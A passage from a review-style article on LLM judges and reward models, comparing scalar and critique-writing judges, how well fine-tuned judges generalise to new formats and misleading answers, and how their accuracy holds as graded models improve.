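The smaller lead on RewardBench, in the second row, is less certain. The reasoning judge took a majority vote over 32 samples, which added 3.8 points. A single critique would therefore have scored about 78%, slightly below the 78.9% scored by a judge that wrote only its verdict.

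*Generative Verifiers* also found that reasoning helped with problems that have a right answer. Using the trained verifier to choose among sampled solutions raised the share of GSM8K school maths problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Zhang and colleagues report that it beat verifiers that only output a score.

Work from 2026 mostly favors judges that write critiques when they are evaluated on fixed tests, with some conditions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained both kinds of judge from the same 3B Llama model on the same data. The one that wrote critiques ranked answers much better, but it lost most of this advantage when used to supply rewards.

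*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares judges that think before answering with judges that write only a letter, at five sizes from 0.6B to 14B. The thinking judges were more accurate on pairs of stories at every size, but the answer-only judges usually trained better policies. The thinking judges were trained with GRPO and the others with SFT, so the accuracy gap can't be attributed to thinking alone. The training method clearly mattered, since a 4B thinking judge scored 60.0% before training, 64.7% after learning to copy a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% after GRPO.

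Whether scalar or generative judges do better may also depend on model size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found scalar models ahead at 7B and 8B, but the scalar models improved little up to 70B, while generative judges improved substantially between 7B and 32B. The base model must also be able to reason. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that training a generative judge from Llama 3.3 70B failed, but then succeeded with a related 49B reasoning model.

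### Does the critique decide the verdict?

If a judge writes its scores first, as JudgeLM does, the explanation can't have produced them. Even a critique written before the scores could be a justification for a choice the model had already made.

A model's internal state seems to contain much of the verdict before the model writes anything. Xie and colleagues asked Qwen3 models whether answers met each criterion in a rubric. They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the verdict from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. With the 1.7B model, the probe had a macro-F1 of 0.835 against GPT-4o's labels on science answers, while the model's written verdicts had 0.443. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" labels. Only the probe was right on 33.0% of decisions, and only the written verdict was right on 7.8%.

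This comparison favours the probe because it was trained on GPT-4o's labels. Fine-tuning the model to write verdicts raised its score to 0.708. A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model would have used it. Still, the result fits the finding in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that early fine-tuned judges behaved much like classifiers.

Other results show that the critique does affect the verdict. Mahan and colleagues improved accuracy by sampling 32 critiques and taking a vote, which would have changed nothing if the verdict were settled before the critique was written.

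Ankner and colleagues have stronger evidence that the scalar layer uses the critiques. They trained the layer on critiques by Llama 3.1 405B, then had it score answers using the judge's own critiques. RewardBench accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the 8B model, to about a point below a scalar model without critiques. Changing the source of the critiques would not have affected a layer that ignored them.

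Better critiques also produce better scores. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), a scalar model built on LLaMA 7B got 54.5% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs without critiques, 66.8% with critiques by Mixtral 8x7B and 75.0% with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo. Some of the gain may come from copying the critique's judgment, since a critique that points out a mistake already contains most of the verdict.

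The critique therefore influences the verdict, but this doesn't prove that the stated reasons are the ones that matter. A more direct test would be to change one reason in a critique and check whether the verdict changes.

### Training on the quality of the reasons

A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, which *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls spurious correctness. In its example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and uses bullet points, while the other is cold. The judge correctly picks the first, but only because a bulleted list is easier to scan. It might then prefer a cold answer with bullet points to a kind one without them.

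J1's basic reward would give that grading full marks. R-Align also checks the reason:

1. Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference explanation for each training pair, knowing which answer is better. Where people have already written reviews, it combines those instead.
2. The judge being trained writes its critique and verdict.
3. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, identifies the decisive points in the reference explanation and checks whether the critique includes them.
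4. The judge receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and the critique passes, and 0 otherwise.

The table compares this with rewarding the verdict alone, for judges built on Qwen3 14B. HelpSteer3 contains human preferences with written feedback. "Bad reason" is the share of correct verdicts whose critique failed the check.

| Training | HelpSteer3: correct, % | Bad reason, % | RewardBench 2: correct, % | Bad reason, % |
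|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for judging | 74.1 | 40.0 | 87.9 | 20.1 |
| Reward for verdict only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 29.0 |
| R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 92.0 | 14.6 |

Rewarding only the verdict made the 14B judge's reasons worse but had little effect on the 8B judge's. R-Align improved the reasons at both sizes, but its effect on accuracy was less consistent. The 14B judge gained clearly on RewardBench 2 and almost nothing on HelpSteer3. Lai and colleagues also report that a score counting only verdicts with good reasons predicts the quality of trained policies much better than accuracy does.

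These figures partly measure resemblance to Gemini. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and checked the critiques in the test, and its own critiques had the lowest rate of bad reasons, 5.6% on HelpSteer3. An answer can be better for several reasons, so a critique that fails the check isn't necessarily wrong. Lai and colleagues reply that other strong models also tend to give matching reasons. GPT-5 in thinking mode, for instance, had a bad-reason rate of 11.7%. Still, the method depends on a proprietary teacher, which verdict-only rewards had made unnecessary.

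*EnGRICH* (2026) uses people's reasons as the standard. GPT-5.5 turns the human feedback on a HelpSteer3 pair into a checklist, then matches the critique's claims to it:

F1 = 2M / (a + h)

M is the amount of matching, a is the number of claims in the critique, and h is the number of points on the checklist. A critique with five claims, three of which match a four-point checklist, scores (2 × 3)/(5 + 4), or 0.67. Adding three irrelevant claims would lower this to 0.50, so a judge can't improve its score by listing every possible fault.

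### Accuracy and cost on current tests

The next table compares recent scalar models with generative judges. The Skywork scores come from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) and the rest from Hu and colleagues. RM-R1 and RRM are reasoning judges that compare pairs of outputs.

| Judge | Design | RewardBench, % | RM-Bench, % | JudgeBench, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 4B | Scalar | 93.4 | 81.6 | 69.3 |
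| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| CE-RM 4B | Critique and score | 89.0 | 79.8 | 73.7 |
| CE-RM 4B, average of four | Critique and score | 90.0 | 83.2 | 76.3 |
| RM-R1 32B | Critique and comparison | 91.4 | 79.1 | 68.6 |
| RRM 32B | Critique and comparison | 91.2 | 82.8 | 75.1 |

Scalar models, which only give a score, lead on RewardBench, even against judges several times their size. Results are close on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges catch subtle errors and resist being swayed by style. Judges that write critiques do better on JudgeBench, where the labels depend on correctness. At 4B parameters, CE-RM leads Skywork by 4.4 points on JudgeBench and trails it by the same amount on RewardBench. The 88.3 reported for a newer reasoning judge is higher still, if the tests are comparable.

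Scalar models are also still improving. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) replaced the usual scoring layer with one that models a distribution of rewards. The new layer beat other scoring layers trained on the same data and base model, and came close to or passed some much larger generative judges without writing any text.

A scalar judgment takes one pass through the model. A critique adds a pass for every token, and voting over several critiques multiplies the number of passes. At JudgeLM's 2023 speeds, 32 critiques of a pair would take about 154 GPU-seconds, compared with 0.3 for scores alone.

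A generative judge can slow a whole training run much less than it slows the judging. Xie and colleagues measured 25.0 hours of judging with an 8B generative judge and 2.3 hours with a 1.7B probe, a difference partly due to the probe's smaller model. The full run took only 26% longer with the generative judge, because many judge calls ran in parallel and both runs also spent time generating the policy's answers and training on them.

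## Do judge models work on formats and tasks they were not trained on?

The judge models of 2023 graded well in the format they had learned but mostly did poorly on other formats and tasks. They often preferred a polished wrong answer to a correct answer in plainer prose. Newer judges trained on several formats and tasks do better, although some reasoning judges from 2025 still fail on unfamiliar tasks. Prompted models also have some of the weaknesses that researchers first attributed to fine-tuning.

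### Four judges on one another's tests

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, first posted by Huang, Qu and colleagues in 2024, is the broadest test of the early judges. They ran the released versions of PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus on all four developers' test sets, changing the prompts only as much as each new format required. The table's last column gives the correlation with the intended scores, and the others give accuracy.

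| Judge | JudgeLM's test, % | PandaLM's test, % | Auto-J's test, % | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus 13B, both answers at once | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.864 (one answer) |
| Prometheus 13B, each answer separately | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.636 |
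| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

Prometheus had the best result on its own test and the worst on the other three. It was trained to score one answer at a time, but the new prompt required two scores in one reply. On JudgeLM's test it was right 24.58% of the time, which is worse than random guessing among "first", "second" and "tie". Its accuracy rose to 54.24% when it scored each answer separately and the higher score won, so much of the failure came from the unfamiliar reply format.

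When it scored each answer separately, Prometheus beat JudgeLM, PandaLM and GPT-3.5 on Auto-J's test. That test requires the right verdict with the two answers in either order, which favours a judge that never sees them side by side. Prometheus was still far behind on the other two tests. Ties on its five-point scale may explain part of this gap, and the prompt also left out the reference answer that Prometheus relies on.

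JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained only to compare answers, and their correlations fell to about 0.4 when they scored single answers. Auto-J, which was trained on both formats, reached 0.614, close to GPT-3.5.

New questions and answers hurt performance much less when the format stayed the same. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM scored within a point of PandaLM itself, and Auto-J scored three points higher than PandaLM. But all four judges had trained only on single questions, and on MT-Bench's two-part conversations their accuracy was 49–55%, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

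### When the worse answer looks better

LLMBar, a test from 2023, contains one set of ordinary pairs of answers and four adversarial sets. In an adversarial pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other does not but looks better, perhaps because it is longer or more fluent. If a user asks for one sentence, the wrong answer might be an elegant paragraph. The table gives each model's accuracy on the ordinary pairs, then its worst and best results on the adversarial sets. For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model, as a classifier.

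| Judge | Ordinary pairs, % | Worst adversarial set, % | Best adversarial set, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 62.0 | 23.1 | 46.8 |
| PandaLM 7B | 59.0 | 16.5 | 42.6 |
| Auto-J 13B | 70.0 | 20.9 | 46.8 |
| Prometheus 7B | 53.0 | 17.4 | 32.6 |
| DeBERTa classifier | 62.0 | 26.9 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 |

Picking an answer at random would score 50%. These judges can also declare a tie, which would count as an error here, so guessing among the three verdicts would score 33% on average. The four judges scored below even that in 13 of their 16 adversarial results because the polished answers misled them.

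Huang and colleagues suggest that models trained to write fluent text come to prefer it. They point out that DeBERTa, which does not generate text, beat all four judges on every adversarial set. Their explanation can be only partial, because GPT-4 also learned to write fluent text and did far better.

Huang and colleagues also did not run the judges' base models, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, on LLMBar without the judge training. GPT-4 is a much stronger model than either, so the results show that the judges were easy to mislead, but not whether fine-tuning was the cause.

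### Single criteria, worked examples and reasoning

Huang and colleagues also asked the judges to grade one quality at a time, including factual accuracy on HaluEval, toxicity on ToxicChat and safety on SALAD-Bench. On HaluEval's dialogues, GPT-4 was right 84.5% of the time, Auto-J 63.1% and Prometheus 7B 51.0%. On SALAD-Bench, GPT-4 reached 98.8%, Auto-J 86.9%, JudgeLM 82.5% and PandaLM 57.0%.

Huang and colleagues then removed the criterion and went back to each judge's original prompt. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 4.1 points for both Auto-J and Prometheus on both HaluEval and ToxicChat. They conclude that the two judges had lost the general ability to follow instructions.

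Auto-J's result on SALAD-Bench does not fit this conclusion, because its accuracy fell to 71.8% without the safety criterion. Auto-J may have been able to use that criterion because the SALAD-Bench prompt defined an unsafe answer in several sentences, whereas the HaluEval instruction was only to grade "about factuality".

Two common prompting techniques, telling the model to reason before its verdict and adding a few graded examples to the prompt, also did little to improve the judges' accuracy. The table shows accuracy on PandaLM's test. Auto-J has no separate result for reasoning because it always reasons first.

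| Judge | Usual prompt, % | Reasoning first, % | Graded examples, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 68.2 | 68.0 | 41.1 |
| PandaLM 7B | 69.0 | 68.0 | 69.0 |
| Auto-J 13B | 72.2 | – | 68.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4 | 70.0 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4 | 75.8 | 77.1 | 64.9 |

When instructed to reason first, JudgeLM and PandaLM still gave their verdicts first, as usual. This is the clearest sign in the study that they no longer followed new instructions. The results with examples are weaker evidence. Huang and colleagues write that reasoning first and adding examples both greatly improved the proprietary models, but the examples lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 10.9 points.

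### Are these judges only classifiers?

Huang and colleagues argue that training a language model on one task with one prompt turns it into a task-specific classifier. Such a model sorts inputs into a few labels by patterns in its training data, regardless of the instructions in the prompt. To test this, they trained three new judges on each of the four datasets: a Vicuna 7B that wrote its verdict as text, the same Vicuna with a new last layer that could only output a label or score, and DeBERTa, which is about a twentieth of Vicuna's size.

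| Judge | JudgeLM's test, % | PandaLM's test, % | Auto-J's test, % | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writes text | 82.4 | 72.4 | 47.6 | 0.826 |
| Vicuna, classifier | 82.2 | 70.9 | 46.8 | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa, classifier | 81.3 | 72.3 | 31.7 | 0.835 |

The ability to write text made almost no difference. DeBERTa nearly matched Vicuna on three of the four tests but did much worse on Auto-J's test, probably because DeBERTa processes at most 512 tokens and many of that test's items are longer.

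The three judges also agreed with one another more than with GPT-4. On JudgeLM's test, the F1 score, which measures the overlap between two sets of verdicts, was 83–85 between any two judges and 64–65 between each judge and GPT-4. On Prometheus's test, the judges' scores correlated with one another at 0.95–0.98 and with GPT-4's at about 0.63.

Shared labels alone would not produce such close agreement. Two judges that correlate with the correct scores at 0.826 and 0.846 and make unrelated errors would correlate with each other at about 0.826 × 0.846, or 0.70. The two Vicuna judges correlated at 0.96, so they made many of the same mistakes. They had probably learned the same clues from the training data, such as the way GPT-4 writes a deliberately mediocre answer.

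This is good evidence that a judge can pass these tests without following instructions or reasoning in words. It is weaker evidence about how the released judges work, because two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Models trained on the same examples also tend to make the same mistakes, whether or not they are classifiers.

A classifier can also handle more than one task. RubriX, a judge by Paramasivam and Rajkumar, generates no text but accepts any rubric the user supplies. The early judges may therefore be narrow more because their training data was uniform than because they reach verdicts as classifiers do. Huang and colleagues still see a use for the early judges on material similar to their training data, with GPT-4 grading the cases in which the judge is least confident.

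### Did fine-tuning cause the failures?

Testing whether a judge works on new formats and tasks requires comparing it with the model it started from. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) did this for judges of images. They trained two judges from the same 30B Qwen model, one by SFT and the other by reinforcement learning with written reasoning. Both judges learned from six datasets to give yes-or-no verdicts on single images. In the new test, they saw two images and had to choose which was safer or which matched a description better. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

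| Judge | Safety, single images | Safety, pairs | Match to description, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 72.8 | 73.1 | 59.4 |
| SFT | 89.5 | 49.4 | 55.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 82.2 | 60.6 |

The SFT judge was the best of the three in the format it was trained on, but about as good as guessing in the new one. Fine-tuning clearly caused the drop here, since the untuned model did equally well in both formats. Reinforcement learning improved safety judgments in both formats, but added only about a point on matching descriptions.

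Only the judge trained by reinforcement learning reasoned before its verdict, so the two judges differ in more than their training method. The advantage may also not extend to other kinds of novelty. When Singh and colleagues tested text judges on unseen questions, nearly all lost accuracy, and those trained by SFT usually lost the least.

Fine-tuning often helps when the format is familiar. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared six fine-tuned judges with their base models and found that most were more robust, but the 3B JudgeLRM was less robust. *JudgeBench* also found that fine-tuned judges tended to beat prompted judges with the same base model.

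Biskupski and Kleber (2026) conclude in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* that specialised models are unsuitable as general-purpose judges. But only one of the five they tested, Prometheus 2 7B, is a judge model. The other four are safety filters such as Llama Guard, which look for harmful text. The tasks for Prometheus included spotting personal information, damage to a brand's reputation and factual errors, in 534 items that one person had labelled. Prometheus did worse than the untuned Qwen2.5 7B on every task except spotting personal information.

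This test was hard for Prometheus 2, which had learned to score single answers from 1 to 5 but here had to give a binary verdict, without reference answers. The baseline, Qwen2.5 7B, was also unusually strong. It was the only general model of up to 8B parameters that passed Biskupski and Kleber's accuracy threshold. Mistral 7B, the model family behind Prometheus 2, failed it, so the low score may reflect an older base model as much as the fine-tuning. Still, the study confirms that Prometheus 2 is rigid, because the model gave unexpected outputs with every prompt except its developers' own.

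### What changes inside the model

In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) looked for the effects of fine-tuning inside Themis, a judge that rates machine-written text. They compared it with Llama 3 8B, the model from which its developers built it. GPT-4o planted one error in each of a set of news summaries, such as a wrong name or a misspelling. Vasava and Jiang ran the judge on the clean and the damaged summary, then copied the internal values of one layer from the clean run into the damaged run. They measured how much this restored the original rating:

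effect = (X_patched − X_damaged) / (X_clean − X_damaged)

X measures how strongly the model favours the clean summary's rating over the damaged summary's at the end of the prompt. If X is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the damaged run and 1 after the copy, the effect is 3/6, or 0.5, so that layer accounts for half of the change.

Themis and untuned Llama worked in much the same way. In both, layers around 13 to 15 of 32 carried information about the error to the end of the prompt, and later layers turned it into a rating. The average effect of the later feed-forward layers was 0.125 in Themis and 0.131 in Llama. Fine-tuning cut the average effect of the earlier feed-forward layers from 0.056 to 0.010, and the rating formed at layer 26 in Themis instead of layer 28. Fine-tuning also made the model more sensitive to errors. Llama changed its rating on only about 39% of the pairs, and Themis did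 so much more often.

So Themis still finds errors using mechanisms that Llama already had. This is evidence against the idea that judge training replaces a general ability with separate shortcuts. However, Vasava and Jiang studied only summaries, used one prompt per judge, and kept only pairs on which the rating changed. Their results can't show what happens when a judge misses an error or is given a new format.

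A judge could still be able to evaluate text but lose the ability to report the result in formats it was not trained on. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes that untuned models have a shared core that evaluates the text and separate parts that produce a score or a label. Prometheus 2, which Vasava and Jiang also examined, needed five worked examples in its prompt before it reliably put the rating first.

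### More formats and more tasks

Developers have tried to make judges more flexible by varying their training data. *Flex-Judge* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge of images on just 1,000 written gradings of text. The gradings originally compared two answers on a scale of 1 to 10, but Ko and colleagues converted them so that the judge also practised scoring single answers and using a scale of 1 to 5.

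On a test of 14 kinds of image task, this judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.332 with people's scores, compared with 0.165 for the untuned Qwen model. When ties were excluded, it agreed with people's choices between two answers 65.5% of the time, compared with 42.5% for the untuned model. Ko and colleagues report that training on mixed formats also helped it rank longer lists of answers, which it had not been trained to do. Prometheus-Vision, which was trained on 150,000 gradings, all of them single scores, had a correlation of 0.213 and could not follow instructions to compare or rank answers.

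As Ko and colleagues trained their judge on more text examples, it improved on JudgeLM's and PandaLM's tests but got worse on images, a decline that those two tests alone would not have revealed.

Training on a second format can also improve a judge's performance in its main one. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) turns single-answer training items into pairs and trains a small judge on both. This raised its macro-F1 on single answers by 2.5 points, to 90.4. Training on both formats had made Prometheus 2 worse at scoring, even though its pairs also came from its single-answer data. The benefit therefore probably depends on how developers construct the pairs.

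FARE was trained on five grading tasks. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* compares it with other judges on When2Call, a test of judgments about tool use. Guessing would score 25%, as on JudgeBench.

| Judge | JudgeBench, % | When2Call, % |
|---|---|---|
| Selene 8B | 21.1 | 56.0 |
| RM-R1 14B | 46.9 | 19.9 |
| RM-R1 32B | 54.3 | 23.9 |
| CompassJudger 32B | 54.6 | 51.9 |
| FARE 8B | 55.7 | 80.3 |
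| FARE 20B | 64.3 | 76.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 59.4 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 84.9 | 75.8 |

RM-R1 reasons before giving a verdict but did worse than guessing on tool use, so reasoning does not guarantee that a judge will handle a new task well. The table has no result for RM-R1's base model, so it is unclear whether training caused the weakness. Selene had the lowest JudgeBench score in the table but beat both RM-R1 and CompassJudger on tool use, so a judge's ranking on one test may not hold on another.

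FARE 20B beat its base model, GPT-OSS-20B, by 15 points and slightly outscored GPT-5, but its developers had put tool-use errors into its training data. The result therefore shows that covering a task in training works well, not that FARE can handle new tasks.

### Misleading answers and new criteria in 2026

Attractive wrong answers still mislead judges, but the gap between fine-tuned and prompted judges has narrowed. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs of answers. In many, the worse answer is better formatted, more confident or at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Without a rubric, the fine-tuned Self-Taught Evaluator was right on 44.3% of pairs, RM-R1 32B on 44.6% and FARE 20B on 54.5%. The prompted models ranged from 38.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 57.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that tend to mislead judges,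 these low scores don't mean that the models grade ordinary answers badly.

Rubrics written by people raised DeepSeek-V3.2 to 84.9% and Gemini 3 Pro to 82.5%, while rubrics the models wrote themselves brought them only to 57.8% and 60.4%. In one example, a user asks for Java code that converts every possible SQL database query for use in MongoDB, another database system. The human rubric rewards an answer that states this is unrealistic and handles a limited set of queries. The model's rubric requires particular libraries and a complete converter, so it favours an answer that falsely claims to cover every query.

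Zhang and colleagues gave the human rubrics only to prompted models, so we don't know whether FARE or RM-R1 would gain as much from them. This matters to anyone who wants an open judge to apply their own standards. *R3* (2025) introduced reasoning judges designed to accept any rubric and reports that they match or beat earlier reward models on standard benchmarks. That is encouraging, but a judge can do well on such benchmarks if the rubric favors the responses it would have chosen anyway.

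A criterion that conflicts with how a judge usually grades is a stricter test. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, ten of them general-purpose, altered definitions of safety. One definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but the models changed only about 5%. When the models judged by the ordinary definition, removing it from the prompt made almost no difference to their accuracy. General-purpose models show this pattern too, although Huang and colleagues had attributed much the same pattern in Auto-J and Prometheus to fine-tuning.

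The models in this test could usually apply a new rule. Most graded perfectly when the definition made only ball sports unsafe, although two of the three fine-tuned safety judges did poorly. It also helped to change the labels. When Alloula and colleagues kept the altered definitions but called the categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the models changed their verdicts more than twice as often.

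## Do judge models still work when the models they grade improve?

Judge models usually lose a few points of accuracy when they grade answers from stronger models than those in their training data. Models not trained as judges lose about as much, so part of the loss occurs because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. Training a new judge on the stronger answers helps, but how much depends on the training method. Most of the evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, who tested judges on maths problems and multiple-choice questions.

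### Separating new questions from new answers

A judge's input can change because people ask new questions or because new models answer the same questions differently. Singh and colleagues write the input as:

X = Q × R × R

Q is the distribution of questions and R is the distribution of answers. R appears twice because the judge compares two answers. Changing only Q or only R shows the effect of each.

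The questions came from two datasets with known right answers. DeepScaleR has 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro has 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to psychology. Nine open models answered each question 20 times and were split into two groups by accuracy.

| Group | Models | Released | Correct on DeepScaleR, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Ministral 8B | June to October 2024 | 17–26 |
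| Strong | Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.3 70B | September 2024 to March 2025 | 42–50 |

Each pair consists of one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so a question is usable only if the model got it right at least once and wrong at least once. If the answers came from different models, a judge could learn to recognise the better model's style instead of checking the reasoning. Singh and colleagues also kept only questions that appear in both the weak and the strong set, so a lower score on one set can't be due to harder questions.

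They trained judges from Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B, each with SFT, DPO or both, for a total of nine settings. GPT-4o was the teacher model. They trained each DeepScaleR judge on 70,000 pairs, none written by the judge's own base model. The scores are consistent accuracy, the share of pairs a judge gets right in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

### Four measures of shelf life

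The 24B judge trained with SFT and DPO shows how the measures work.

| | Tested on weak answers, % | Tested on strong answers, % |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on weak answers | 71.4 | 65.2 |
| Trained on strong answers | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Let A be accuracy, with the subscript giving the test answers, and let J be the judge, with the subscript giving its training answers.

| Measure | Formula | In this example |
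|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | A_strong(J_weak) − A_weak(J_weak) | 65.2 − 71.4 = −6.2 |
| RefreshAdvantage | A_strong(J_strong) − A_strong(J_weak) | 71.1 − 65.2 = +5.9 |
| BackCompatibility | A_weak(J_strong) − A_weak(J_weak) | 68.5 − 71.4 = −2.9 |
| CompatibilityShift | A_weak(J_strong) − A_strong(J_strong) | 68.5 − 71.1 = −2.6 |

FutureProof is the change in an old judge's accuracy when it grades stronger answers. RefreshAdvantage is the accuracy gained on those answers by training a new judge on them. BackCompatibility is the accuracy lost by using the new judge on older answers, and CompatibilityShift compares the new judge's accuracy on older and newer answers.

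### Results on maths and general knowledge

The next table gives the first three measures on DeepScaleR, in percentage points.

| Judge | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama 8B, DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral 8B, SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral 8B, DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
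| Ministral 8B, both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
| Mistral 24B, SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| Mistral 24B, DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 24B, both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 |

All nine old judges did worse on stronger answers, by 3.6 points on average. Retraining helped in every setting, but SFT judges gained at most 2 points, while the others gained 4 to 7.6. On older answers, the retrained judges scored 1.1 points lower than the old ones on average, though they scored higher in three settings. A developer can therefore usually replace an old judge without much harm.

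Singh and colleagues write that larger judges gain more from retraining, but the table shows no clear effect of size. They also write that the 24B judge gained 7.6 points with DPO, but their figure and raw scores show a gain of 4.4. Ministral 8B, trained with both methods, is the judge that gained 7.6.

Each test set has 2,500 pairs, so chance could move the difference between two independent sets by up to about 2.8 points. Some of the smaller drops could be noise. The consistent direction of all nine results is more convincing, although the judges shared many of the same test pairs.

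On MMLU-Pro, Singh and colleagues tested only the Ministral and Mistral judges. Accuracy on stronger answers fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points, and retraining raised it by 1.3 to 4.4 points. On older answers, the retrained judges ranged from 0.2 points less accurate to 1.4 points more accurate. Singh and colleagues suggest that the losses are smaller because MMLU-Pro depends more on knowledge than on long reasoning. These judges were also less accurate to begin with, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

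### Is the judge out of date, or are the answers harder to grade?

FutureProof can't be used to answer this, because moving from weak to strong answers changes both how familiar the answers are and how hard they are to grade. Singh and colleagues also report raw scores for the three base models before any judge training. On DeepScaleR, the base models were 2.7 to 4.7 points less accurate on strong answers than on weak ones. Their average drop was 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the trained judges. Training on weak answers raised accuracy by 19.4 points on weak answers and 19.3 on strong ones, so almost all of the improvement carried over.

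This comparison may understate the harm from outdated training. The base models scored only 28–41%, not far above guessing, so their scores had less room to fall.

RefreshAdvantage avoids the problem by comparing two judges on the same pairs, one trained on weak answers and the other on strong ones. In all nine settings, switching to strong training data helped accuracy more on strong answers than on weak ones, by an average of 5.2 points, so judges do adapt to the kind of answers they train on. If strong answers were simply better training material, the new judges should also have improved on weak answers, but on DeepScaleR most did not.

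The design shows that difficulty and unfamiliarity both affect the judges' scores, but not how large each effect is. The old judges scored 3.6 points lower on strong answers than on weak ones, while the new judges scored 1.6 points higher. If the base models are the right measure of difficulty, then difficulty explains almost all of the 3.6-point drop. If instead unfamiliar answers lower the scores of old and new judges equally, difficulty accounts for (3.6 − 1.6)/2, or 1.0 point of the drop, and unfamiliarity for (3.6 + 1.6)/2, or 2.6 points.

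Other evidence also suggests that strong models' mistakes are harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 general-purpose models could mark individual solutions as right or wrong. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3 32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

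This fall is much larger than any in the shelf-life study. One likely reason is that a judge comparing a correct and an incorrect answer has to choose one, while a judge marking single answers can accept everything. A more capable judge did not help much either. When Zhou and colleagues filtered strong models' maths answers with GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B, the share of correct answers rose by at most about 10 points. The two studies share several researchers, so they do not independently confirm each other.

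### Updating an old judge

A developer can also continue training the old judge on new answers instead of training a new one. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO on DeepScaleR. Each table cell gives accuracy on strong answers, then on weak ones.

| Base model | Old judge, % | Updated judge, % | New judge, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 33.9 / 39.4 | 37.2 / 40.1 | 40.9 / 39.6 |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9 / 56.4 | 54.8 / 55.3 | 59.2 / 57.2 |
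| Mistral 24B | 65.4 / 68.6 | 66.1 / 66.8 | 69.7 / 66.3 |

When grading strong answers, judges trained from scratch score 3.7 to 4.3 points higher than updated ones, which contradicts Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the advantage of training from scratch largely disappears. Their figure shows the updated judge's gain over the old judge falling to nearly zero, which means the update hardly helped. Only the Llama judge improved by more than a point.

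The updates also made only one pass through the strong answers instead of three, so longer training might have closed some of the gap. The results depended on β, the DPO setting that controls how closely a judge stays to its starting point. The table uses β = 1. With β = 0.1, the Llama judge reached 38.4% on strong answers, but the other two fell below the old judges, to 53.1% and 62.4%. Singh and colleagues did not try the obvious alternative of training a judge from scratch on a mixture of old and new answers.

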